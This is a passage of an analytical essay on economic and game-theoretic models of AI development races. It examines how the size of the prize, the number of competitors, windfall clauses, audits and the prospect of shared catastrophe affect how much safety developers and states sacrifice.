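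Going from a small prize to an enormous one changes a great deal, but making an enormous prize ten times larger changes nothing, because the prize doesn't appear in either threshold. The table below is calculated from Han and colleagues' payoffs, with 100 rounds, a market worth 4 per round, a cost of 1 per round for precautions and no inspections. In it, a reckless developer competes against one who begins safely and then copies the rival's previous move.

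| Prize | Developers earn more if all are safe when the risk is above | Safety spreads when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% |
| 100 | 45% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 77% |

Without a prize, developers can sustain caution by copying each other's last move. A reckless developer gains an advantage for one round, after which the other matches it and both lose the benefits of mutual caution. A large prize removes this deterrent, because a head start of one round is enough to win everything. The one-shot model's conclusion therefore still holds in a repeated race for dominance. Repetition does encourage caution in ordinary commercial competition, where next year's sales matter about as much as this year's.

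Han and colleagues warn against regulating every AI race in the same way. In the first row of the table, developers facing a risk between 26% and 50% are more cautious than is good for their earnings, and the paper recommends encouraging them to take more risks. That advice depends on whose welfare counts, and the model counts only the developers' earnings, not harm to people outside the race. A 40% risk may be a reasonable gamble for a company if the danger is a failed product, but not if it is a disaster that kills bystanders.

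Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the setback destroys the safe rival's earnings too. In a short race for a large prize, the thresholds did not change. A safe developer who has lost the race has little left to lose, so sharing the damage hardly changes what anyone stands to gain.

### When some racers matter more than others

In Han and colleagues' model, every developer is equally likely to race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on networks, where each developer competes with its neighbours and copies them. On a square grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours, almost nothing changed. On networks with a few highly connected developers and many with only a few links, recklessness became less common, and the range of risk in which developers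 harm themselves by racing shrank but did not disappear.

The highly connected developers tended to be safer in short races, and others copied them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made some of these developers always act safely, the rest often did too. This suggests that a government could improve safety a lot by regulating a few influential companies.

I would not rely on that result for the race among frontier developers. The simulated populations had about 1,000 members, whereas only a handful of companies compete at the frontier and they all watch one another, which looks more like the population in which everyone interacts with everyone else. The benefit also nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links. Well-connected developers were influential largely because they took part in more races and so earned more.

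### Giving away part of the prize

If the gap between winning and losing drives the cuts, developers could agree to make it smaller. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit, before any of them has a serious prospect of extremely large profits, to donating a significant part of such profits. The clause would take effect only when a company's annual profits exceeded "a substantial fraction of the world's total economic output", according to *Democratising AI* (2023). Its main purpose was to spread the benefits of AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model to see whether it would also make the race safer.

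Promising to donate part of the prize lowers the risk of disaster, because a team that loses still benefits from the winner's donations. Suppose the three teams in the earlier example, with W = 50, L = 5, μ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, each promise to give away half of what they win, and value a dollar given to good causes at 70 cents. The winner now gets 25 from the half it keeps and 17.5 from the half it donates, or 42.5 altogether. A loser's original 5 falls to 2.5, because the winner keeps only half the prize, but the loser also gets 17.5 from the donations, for a total of 20. The enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.53, and the risk of disaster from 63% to 37%.

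The clause also raises each team's expected payoff across winning, losing and disaster from 7.4 to 17.3. The teams give up part of the prize, but without the clause they would usually have lost or destroyed all of it.

Bova and colleagues find that this holds quite widely. In their main example, which has two companies with an enmity of 0.5, μ = 2 and public information during the race, both gain by pledging the entire windfall if they value donated money at least about 60% as much as money they keep. The more dangerous the race, the more they gain from the clause. A company that already knows it is ahead may still want a clause. Its best choice is the smallest pledge that makes total safety possible, provided it doesn't dislike the good causes too much.

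The worse a disaster would be, the more the winner has to share. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studied two countries deciding when to deploy an AI that could dominate the loser. He calculated the share the loser must get to keep either country from deploying before the benefits outweigh the expected harm to both. If the expected harm to each country equals the cost of the project, the share is one third. As the expected harm grows, the share approaches one half, where there is no prize for going first.

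The clause's main weakness is that it depends on the winner keeping its promise. Bova and colleagues argue that companies wouldn't want to withdraw in the middle of the race, and they propose that the clause should bind nobody until all competitors have signed. Neither would make the winner keep its promise after the race. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with an enormous windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A company or state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the court. The clause is therefore less believable when the prize is dominance than when it is money, even though it would be most useful when the prize is dominance.

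Dominance is also hard to share. A company can give half of its profits to charity, but a state has no obvious way to give away half of its military superiority, and its rivals would be foolish to rely on a promise not to use the rest.

In ordinary commercial rivalry, the prize can be too small to trigger a windfall clause. Even the revenue that Goldman Sachs forecast for Anthropic in 2030 would be less than 1% of world output, and the profit would be smaller still. Companies could compete fiercely for sums of that size for years without reaching a threshold meant for a transformed economy. Unless they already expected a much larger windfall, the clause would not deter them from cutting safety work in the meantime.

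### Cheaper safety and uneven disasters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. This assumption is not very restrictive, because changing the rate has the same effect as changing μ. If full safety slowed a team half as much, skipping it would give the team half the advantage, which is equivalent to doubling μ. In the example with W = 50, the risk would fall from 63% to 26%. Making safety work faster to do can therefore reduce the risk even if teams remain just as eager to win.

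A constant rate is harder to defend, because testing probably finds the most obvious problems in the first few weeks and less after that. Tan assumes diminishing returns, with the chance of a safe AI rising quickly at first and then more slowly. A hurried developer would then give up the least productive tests first. A mild race might add little danger, but an intense one would be much more dangerous because developers would start to drop the tests that mattered most.

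The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Some disasters would mainly hurt the developer responsible, such as its AI wrecking its own systems. If the losers in the three-team example still get L when the winner's AI fails, weighing the benefit of a cut against its harm as before gives a risk of 17% instead of 33% when W is 10, and 57% instead of 63% when W is 50. The risk falls because teams have less to fear from losing to a reckless rival if its failure won't affect them. This makes little difference with the larger prize, because losing is already almost as bad as disaster.

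In Tan's model of a race between two countries, the chance of disaster is the same whichever country deploys first, and both would suffer the same damage. The damage therefore cancels out when a country compares leading with following, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster doesn't make it wait. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the damage doesn't cancel out, because a team that cuts safety to win makes a disaster more likely than it would have been under a more careful rival. Fear of disaster can restrain a leader only if the leader believes its own choice affects the risk. Tan acknowledges that countries may in practice be unequally exposed to a disaster, and leaves that case for future work.

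Finally, a disaster may be far worse than losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, say they depart from Armstrong and colleagues by allowing the harm from uncontrolled AI to exceed the benefit of winning. The older model can represent this too, as lower enmity, because a worse disaster makes the gap between winning and losing relatively smaller. If D is the value of a disaster, the enmity is (W − L)/(W − D). With W = 50 and L = 5, lowering D from 0 to −50 cuts the enmity from 0.9 to 0.45 and the risk from 63% to 26%.

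Roussel and colleagues give two states a cruder choice, to pause or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas weigh the prize for winning against the harm of a catastrophe. Suppose the states are level, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Each will then pause alongside the other only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser gets 30% of the value of winning, the figure falls to 0.8. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Roussel and colleagues list the single choice as a limitation, along with the assumption that the race ends when somebody wins. A losing state might carry on and build its own dangerous AI, and everyone's safety would then no longer depend only on the winner's precautions.

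## Why each racer counts only part of the danger

When a company takes risks to win a race, it alone gains the better chance of winning, but a disaster would also ruin its rivals, and it has no reason to count their losses. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls the uncounted part of the danger the hazard externality. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, he calculates how fast companies would go because of this externality and how much faster the prize makes them go. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, he assumes that any company's AI could cause the disaster, even if that company loses the race.

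### What a month of delay does

Gan follows three companies from the first AI that can automate the engineering behind AI research to an AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. When they race, each puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research. They reach the second AI in 18 months and face a 75% chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything all three have at stake.

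These companies can't cut safety research because Gan's model fixes its share. Instead, they accept more danger by reaching powerful AI before they have learned enough to make it safe.

A powerful model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces both dangers. Slowing down also adds danger, because a company then spends longer at each dangerous level of capability.

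Slowing down from racing speed would remove much more danger than it would add. Gan measures both effects in cumulative hazard, H, the sum of the monthly rates of disaster over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance. If all three companies took a month longer, their extra safety knowledge would lower H by about 0.11, and the longer exposure would raise it by about 0.03. The net reduction of 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3%, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

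If people learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the exposure, and neither the companies nor a regulator would have a reason to slow down. Gan chose the rate of learning so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. An early pause would reduce the risk much less if safety research can't make progress until the dangerous models exist.

### What a company gains by arriving a month earlier

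A company that slows down alone gets only part of the 8.3% reduction. Its AI creates a third of the danger, so delaying it by a month removes about 2.75%.

The company loses two things by waiting. Money is worth slightly more if it comes sooner, and Gan sets this discount rate at 0.25% a month. The company also becomes less likely to win. When the three companies are level, each has a one in three chance, and a month's lead would raise one company's chance to about 35%. The prize is worth three times what each company would have without it, so the better chance raises the expected value of the company's stake by about 2.5%. Arriving a month earlier is therefore worth 2.75%, and the added danger reduces the value of the stake by the same amount. The company gains nothing by changing its speed, so the race is in a Nash equilibrium.

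The general condition for racing companies is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The symbols mean the following:

- V is the hazard that one more month of delay would remove if every company slowed down.
- N is the number of companies.
- r is the monthly discount rate.
- κ is how strongly the prize depends on speed. Gan sets it at 0.075, so that a year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.
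- π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, which is 0.5 here.

The condition follows from the comparison above. A month saved is worth r + κ(N − 1)π/N to a company, and the company counts only V/N of the danger. Multiplying both by N gives the formula.

A shared rule on speed slows every company at once, so no company's chance of winning changes. The companies then lose only the discounting when they delay, and the delay removes the full V. They do best to keep slowing down until V = r.

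A company's hurdle is the amount of hazard a month of delay must remove before the company accepts the delay. For racing companies the hurdle is 8.3%, made up of 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest over the prize. Under a common rule only the 0.25% remains, so racing companies reject delays that remove up to 33 times as much hazard as the rule would require.

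That breakdown makes the hazard externality look less important than it is. The contest adds only 2.5% to what a company gains from a month. It counts for 7.5% in the hurdle because the company ignores two thirds of the danger, which triples the weight of everything it gains from speed. The table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest and the externality one at a time. The 37 months in the second row are calculated from his formula for arrival dates.

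| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company fully counts the danger from its own AI | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

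The contest's share of the extra risk depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the original risk and the risk under the common rule. If he removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. None of these figures is the contest's true share, because the two forces multiply each other.

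Under the common rule, each company's expected payoff, calculated from the paper's numbers, would be more than three times as high as in the race. The companies would wait longer for their money but would probably survive to receive it.

The rule behind the 69 months would nearly halt capability research, though. Companies would put 0.06% of their computing power into it, and they would still finish because their total computing power doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over the period. Gan acknowledges that this growth is an assumption. Companies that had almost stopped improving their models might not keep buying chips that fast. If the rule could delay the finish by at most twelve months, the best version of the rule would lower the risk only to 47%.

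Even the common rule ignores losses to everyone outside the industry, because it maximises the companies' expected earnings. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that would both stop earning profits after a disaster, and note that both would be easier to keep to a slow pace if they also counted society's losses.

### A larger or smaller prize

Changing the size of the prize while leaving κ at 0.075 shows the prize's effect most clearly, because speed still matters just as much for winning. If the prize is worth only as much as what each company has without it, π is 0.25. The contest's share of the hurdle is then 0.075 × 2 × 0.25, or 3.75%, and the total hurdle falls to 4.5%. The companies cut capability research to 8.4% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 49%.

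| Prize, relative to what each company has without it | π | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Equal | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 49% |
| Three times as large | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 0.75 | 12% | 95% | 81% |

As in the older model, the prize matters only in relation to what a company would have without it. A winner who could dominate everyone might leave the losers with almost nothing, which would push π towards 1. That would hardly change the last row, because the companies are already spending everything on capability research except the fixed 5% for safety.

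Gan takes the prize to be commercial leadership, and his method can't distinguish a race for dominance from a race for customers. Measuring the speed of the race gives only the product of κ and π, so it can't show how large the prize is unless we also know how much a lead is worth. The race would be equally fast if the prize made up 90% of what was at stake and a year's lead improved a company's odds by a factor of about 1.6, or if the prize made up only 25% and a year's lead improved them sixfold.

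### What Gan puts in and what he finds

The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgment. In the same example, 40% is the risk that would remain if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan applied that figure to a twelve-month pause instead, and assumed several other numbers, including the size of the prize.

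Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research and then chose κ to make that their best choice, so the model doesn't predict that companies will race this fast. It shows that if they did so while believing the danger was this great, discounting and the hazard externality would be far too weak to explain their behaviour. In the model, the contest explains the rest because Gan includes no other reason to hurry.

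Real companies may think the danger is smaller. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at racing speed, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. At that risk, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes 20%. The companies also have much less reason to want a rule because, by the same calculation as before, it would raise their expected payoffs by about a fifth instead of more than tripling them.

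The companies would go at least this fast at any risk below about 12%, even if speed did nothing to help them win. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were between 5% and 10%. He points out that his figure should be higher than these estimates, because it assumes that companies build this AI and race. But a chief executive who thought the risk of racing was 10% could go at full speed without considering dominance at all. The claim that the prize drives the race is therefore weak except for developers who think they are taking enormous risks.

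The calibration also fails if progress is very fast. When the whole period takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies spend half their computing power on capability research. The dangerous months then come so close together that hurrying through them avoids more risk. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead, the companies race as fast as they can.

### Why safety spending and audits don't slow the race

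A government could require more safety research without limiting speed. Suppose it made every company raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. In Gan's model, safety knowledge would then grow about 60% faster. If the companies kept capability research at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 46%, according to a calculation from his formulas.

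But the companies wouldn't keep it there. With less danger left to remove, another month of delay would do less good, while arriving first would be worth as much as before. They would raise capability research to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. The faster race would cancel about a quarter of the safety gain. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the risk would be 4.1%.

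The offset is probably smaller in practice. In Gan's model, companies can abandon their customers because he leaves out the revenue that customers bring in during the race. For the same reason, a company in the model that could choose its own safety spending would raise it, using computing power taken from customers. So the model is better evidence about why companies hurry than about why they would cut safety work.

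Audits alone wouldn't slow the modelled race either. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls and outside audits at AI companies but sets no limit on speed, so each company would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, but Gan finds that when safety research becomes more productive, companies offset 26% to 34% of the improvement by going faster.

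This result applies to audits that leave the company free to proceed. An auditor who could hold back a model until it was safe enough would limit speed as well as check safety, and Gan does not model that case.

In theory, companies could also slow down without any rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. Each company's research would advance everyone's AI, so the company would bear the full danger in proportion to the time it saved. The companies would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan warns that real publication comes late and leaves out some private research, and that foreign rivals can read it too.

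### More companies

Gan finds that adding companies makes each one race harder. If the prize stays three times as large as what each company has without it, the hurdle is 5.0% with two companies, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two companies would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and run a 53% risk, while four would put in 95%, the most they can, and run an 81% risk.

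This calculation assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same as companies join, so each company is responsible for a smaller share of it. If each company's AI instead stayed just as dangerous as more companies joined, companies might slow down. The total risk would still rise in every case Gan tried, from one company to five, because there would be more dangerous projects.

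In Gan's model, each company brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a fixed pool of resources split among companies, each of which divides its share between speed and safety. Speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, and safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. When there are more companies, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. This is closer to corner-cutting than anything in Gan's model, because the resources for speed are taken directly from safety.

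Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. An invented example shows why this is rational. Suppose a company values its own safe success at 10, a rival's safe success at 0 and a catastrophe at −20, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so the company would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival will win otherwise, staying out is worth −8, because the company would still suffer any catastrophe the rival caused. Dziuda, who teaches at the Harris School of Public Policy, told the school (2026) that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

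The damage cancels out in much the same way in Tan's race between two countries. This can't happen in Gan's model, where a catastrophe reduces a company's payoff to zero but never below it. Gan's companies may race much too fast, but they would never prefer that nobody built the AI.

The heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology, perhaps partly because companies can end up in a race that all of them regret. Bueno de Mesquita said companies might support industry-wide rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That is a plausible motive, though a company could also call for rules to impress the public or burden smaller competitors.

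Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, and that in a crowded race it makes catastrophe more likely once somebody reaches AGI. With few enough companies, extra resources make catastrophe less likely, plausibly because success is then worth having and companies spend more to protect it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three companies more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both speed and safety. If that policy reduced the number to one, the remaining company would have the dominance that the others feared.

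A publicly funded project that joined the race and put safety ahead of speed might encourage private competitors to be more careful, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. Whether it would depends on how rivals react when one competitor holds back.

### When one company holds back

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all may end up better off. Rivals have to believe the commitment, since a company that only promised caution could secretly keep racing.

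Gan finds a weaker response. If one of his three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Most of that fall comes from the careful company's own AI being safer, since the risk would have dropped to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't slowed down at all (again calculated from the paper's formulas). The careful company's chance of winning would fall from one in three to about one in a hundred.

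Rivals cut back less in response to a milder limit. If one company cuts capability research to 10% of its computing power, its two rivals reduce theirs only to 46%, and the risk is 68%. If all three companies kept to the 10% limit, the risk would fall to 52%.

When one company holds back, its rivals can even speed up, because its restraint affects them in two opposite ways. They are now more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But an extra month's lead may also gain them more than before, because they are in a closer contest with fewer serious opponents. If one of N evenly matched companies holds back slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company has without it. With two companies, the rival always slows down. The prize must be more than three times as large with three companies, and more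 than fifteen times with five. In Gan's main example, which has three companies, the prize is exactly three times as large, so a small act of restraint gets no response.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' optimism therefore fits Gan's model best when only two companies compete or when the prize is enormous, as dominance would be. When several companies compete for a more ordinary commercial prize, rivals may speed up if one company slows down a little.

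A voluntary agreement among all the companies would also be fragile. At the common rule's pace, a company that secretly sped up would gain 2.75% for each month it saved and count less than 0.1% in added danger. Its incentive to cheat would be about 33 times as strong as its incentive not to, even though every company would be better off if nobody cheated.

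## When fear of disaster or doubt about the prize stops a race

A company that secretly breaks an agreement to go slowly can gain a lead before anyone responds. If its rivals notice, they can start racing too, and the company may end up worse off than if it had kept its word. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have worked out when that threat could hold companies back. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they recount that Demis Hassabis was asked at the World Economic Forum that January whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If both men meant it, their companies could pause without caring less about winning, but each would need a reason to believe that the other would stop.

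### Two companies that can watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two companies decides at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can strike at any time, but only while the more advanced company is beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

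Suppose a company at full speed makes one unit of progress per period, which adds 10% to its own profits (α) and takes 6% from its rival's (β). If both companies race, their profits grow by about 4% a period. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and both companies keep pace with it, their profits grow by 2%. Racing together therefore earns them an extra 2% a period, which isn't worth a hazard above 2% a period. This lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below it, pacing can't last, because either company could do better by racing, whatever its rival did.

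When the hazard is above the lower cutoff, pacing can last, because each company expects the other to answer a breach by racing. Mutual racing can also last, because a company that slows down alone gives up half its own progress, worth 5% a period, while its rival keeps taking its profits as fast as before. This loss, (1 − g)α, is the upper cutoff. Above it, a company in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so mutual racing breaks down. When the hazard is between 2% and 5%, the companies could settle into either pattern, and although both would prefer pacing, neither can bring it about alone.

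If dominance mostly means taking from the loser, a larger prize raises α and β by the same amount. Because the difference between them doesn't change, the lower cutoff stays at 2% however large the prize is. Two companies that could each ruin the other may therefore still do best by holding back together, which is a good argument that even an enormous prize doesn't make reckless racing inevitable. But the upper cutoff rises with the prize, so mutual racing remains possible at much higher levels of danger.

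A larger prize also makes secrecy more harmful. Companies use their best AI models internally before releasing them, and a rival may see only the released ones. In a version of the paper's model with this delay, a company can race unseen until it releases its new AI models, and by then it has a lead that its rival can't eliminate. The table applies the paper's formulas to invented profit figures, with safety knowledge advancing at half its full speed and companies discounting future profits by 8% a period. The last column assumes a 3% hazard.

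| A unit of progress adds to own profits | and takes from the rival's | Pacing can last above a hazard of | Mutual racing breaks down above | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% | 6.3 periods |
| 20% | 16% | 2% | 10% | 2.1 periods |
| 40% | 36% | 2% | 20% | 0.9 periods |

The cutoffs in the table apply when companies see each other's progress immediately. With any delay, mutual racing is stable however great the danger. If two companies are level and one expects the other to race regardless, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, because the other company's AI will still be ahead. An outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay by working inside each company and reporting on unreleased models. The table's percentages can't be compared directly with estimates of real risk, because the length of a period depends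 on how fast AI advances.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the first row would fall to 0.8% and 2%, because the companies would give up less by waiting for it. But in Gan's model, where companies can't punish one another for speeding up, they respond to better safety research by going faster, which offsets part of the gain.

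The pacing strategy is demanding for the leader, though, who has to wait for its rival to catch up before both move forward together. A leader who expects its rival to race regardless has no reason to wait. In one of the paper's examples, such a leader would earn about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival drew level than by racing on. If safety research has already fallen too far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting for the research to catch up would take too long. Restraint is therefore easier to begin while AI is still fairly safe, but that is also when people have the least evidence that they need it.

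*Racing to Ruin* assumes that companies can't restart once they have stopped, and that only development is dangerous. If each company sees at once when the other stops, the race can't go on forever. Eventually the danger is so great that a company would stop if its rival did, even though it could get ahead by continuing. Either can then stop first, knowing that the other will follow. In one example, progress raises a company's profits at a rate of 0.3 per period by improving its product and 0.5 by winning a larger share of the market. The race ends by the time the hazard reaches the sum of the two, 0.8. If progress didn't affect market share, the race would end at 0.3. Competition for market share therefore makes the companies accept far more danger, but only up to a limit. If they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is no limit, and both may keep going until disaster, which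 is certain to come eventually.

### Why a shared disaster might deter nobody

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion about his two countries, because a disaster would do them the same damage whichever one deployed the AI, so it doesn't affect their choice. Suppose the project costs 1 unit, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would do 10 units of damage to each country. If a safe AI is worth 2 to the winner and nothing to the loser, the country that deploys it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 1, or −1.4. The other country expects −2. Both expect a loss from the race, but each would rather deploy first than let its rival do so.

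In this example, deploying is better than following whenever a safe AI is worth more than 1.25, however much harm a disaster would do. But deploying is better than having no AI at all only if a safe AI is worth more than 3.75. Tan calls the range between the two figures the suicide region. If the harm from a disaster were 100 instead of 10, the region would extend to 26.25, so a worse disaster would make more deployments irrational without preventing any of them.

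The likelihood of a disaster does affect the threshold. If the AI had just a 50% chance of being safe, deploying would be better than following only above 2, because the winner would be less likely to get its prize.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models also share the damage from a disaster, so shared damage can't explain why they sometimes stop. The models differ from Tan's in what each side expects to happen if it waits. In the example, two countries that both held back would each get 0, much better than −1.4. Tan doesn't compare deploying with that outcome, because he models a race already under way in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default". A country that waits therefore loses the prize without making anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company that waits may lead its rival to wait too.

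Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much depends on this assumption. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the destruction a war would bring does deter it. With the numbers above, his formula for a nuclear first strike gives a threshold of 3.75 instead of 1.25. The suicide region is thus the range in which countries would hold back if they trusted each other to do the same. Tan's assumption fits a rival about to deploy in secret much better than it fits a race in which both sides have years to go and can watch each other.

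Tan also shows how fear of disaster can speed up a race. Suppose one country believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If it expects the rival to deploy, it would lose 3 by watching. It would also lose 3 by deploying first, even if its own AI were worth nothing, so it would deploy for any prize at all. The worse the disaster, the more such a country gains by deploying before a rival it considers careless. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about Google, and Anthropic's about OpenAI. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would not by itself slow the race and would speed up anyone who thought they were safer than their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, learning that the hazard is higher makes pacing easier to sustain.

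### When governments would prefer to pause

Roussel and colleagues find that whether two states pause or race depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, who is ahead, and how much uncertainty there is. The table applies their formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing, with the same 15% risk from racing as before. A figure of 5 means a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good.

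| | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, little uncertainty | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| Level, more uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| One ahead, little uncertainty | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched states are in much the same position as Fudenberg and Koh's companies. In a wide range of cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause and would race otherwise. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes restraint easier, because a state can't be as sure that giving up safety will win it the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, similarly find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly affects who wins.

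In the last row, one state's lead is a third larger than the ground its rival could make up by racing. The leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It has little to gain from going faster, so it is fairly willing to pause, but the laggard may then decide to race. If only the laggard races, it wins 38% of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. If the lead were two and a half times as large, the laggard might still race, but it would win so rarely that the risk would fall to about 0.4%.

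Stafford, Trager and Dafoe are more optimistic about laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, a laggard that is not very capable, or that faces only moderate rivalry, holds back until it catches up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, even a laggard with almost no chance of winning may race, because it can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, so it risks very little by trying. In both models, restraint is less likely when the states are more hostile to each other.

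Roussel and colleagues' result supports a ban on superintelligence less than it may appear to. In their formulas, a state that pauses takes every precaution but can still win, and one of the two states always builds superintelligence in the end. A ban that nobody expected to end would offer no chance of winning, so governments might find it harder to accept than a pause.

The paper argues that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, and so more likely to want a pause. It cites a March 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month halt, a declaration on catastrophic risks by 28 countries that November, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. This suggests that more people took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that any government thought a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The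 model compares the harm of a catastrophe with the value of winning, and belief in that value was also spreading through Washington in those years.

### Whether a lead would bring dominance

Governments might also lose interest in racing if they came to doubt that the winner would dominate. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI may improve in many small steps, none of which is decisive. A country thirty steps along might dominate one at fifteen, but not one at twenty-nine. They add that military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics may limit how fast even a brilliant AI could manufacture them.

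A large lead may also be hard to keep. Competitors can train their own models on the answers that a leading model gives to ordinary customers, and states can steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the most determined attacks by the most capable states. Reaching level four or five would take far more than a few months of fixes. A state that can't catch up could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and it would have more reason to do so as the leader got closer to dominance.

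An intelligence explosion might produce a large lead before rivals could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would dominate. They don't consider any of these points conclusive. For instance, AI might help companies protect their models, and each new model might find better training methods that extend its developer's lead. The argument about small steps is the most persuasive, because it doesn't require a rival to steal or destroy anything. But it depends on AI progress staying slow enough for the runner-up to remain only a few steps behind.

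In Armstrong and colleagues' model, moderate doubt about the prize does little to make a race safer. In the earlier example of three teams that don't know anyone's capability, the risk of disaster was 63% when winning was worth 50 and 33% when it was worth 10. If the teams are unsure which value is right and give the larger one an even chance, the risk is still 60%. If they give it only one chance in ten, the risk is 48%, so even a small chance of the larger prize keeps them taking large risks.

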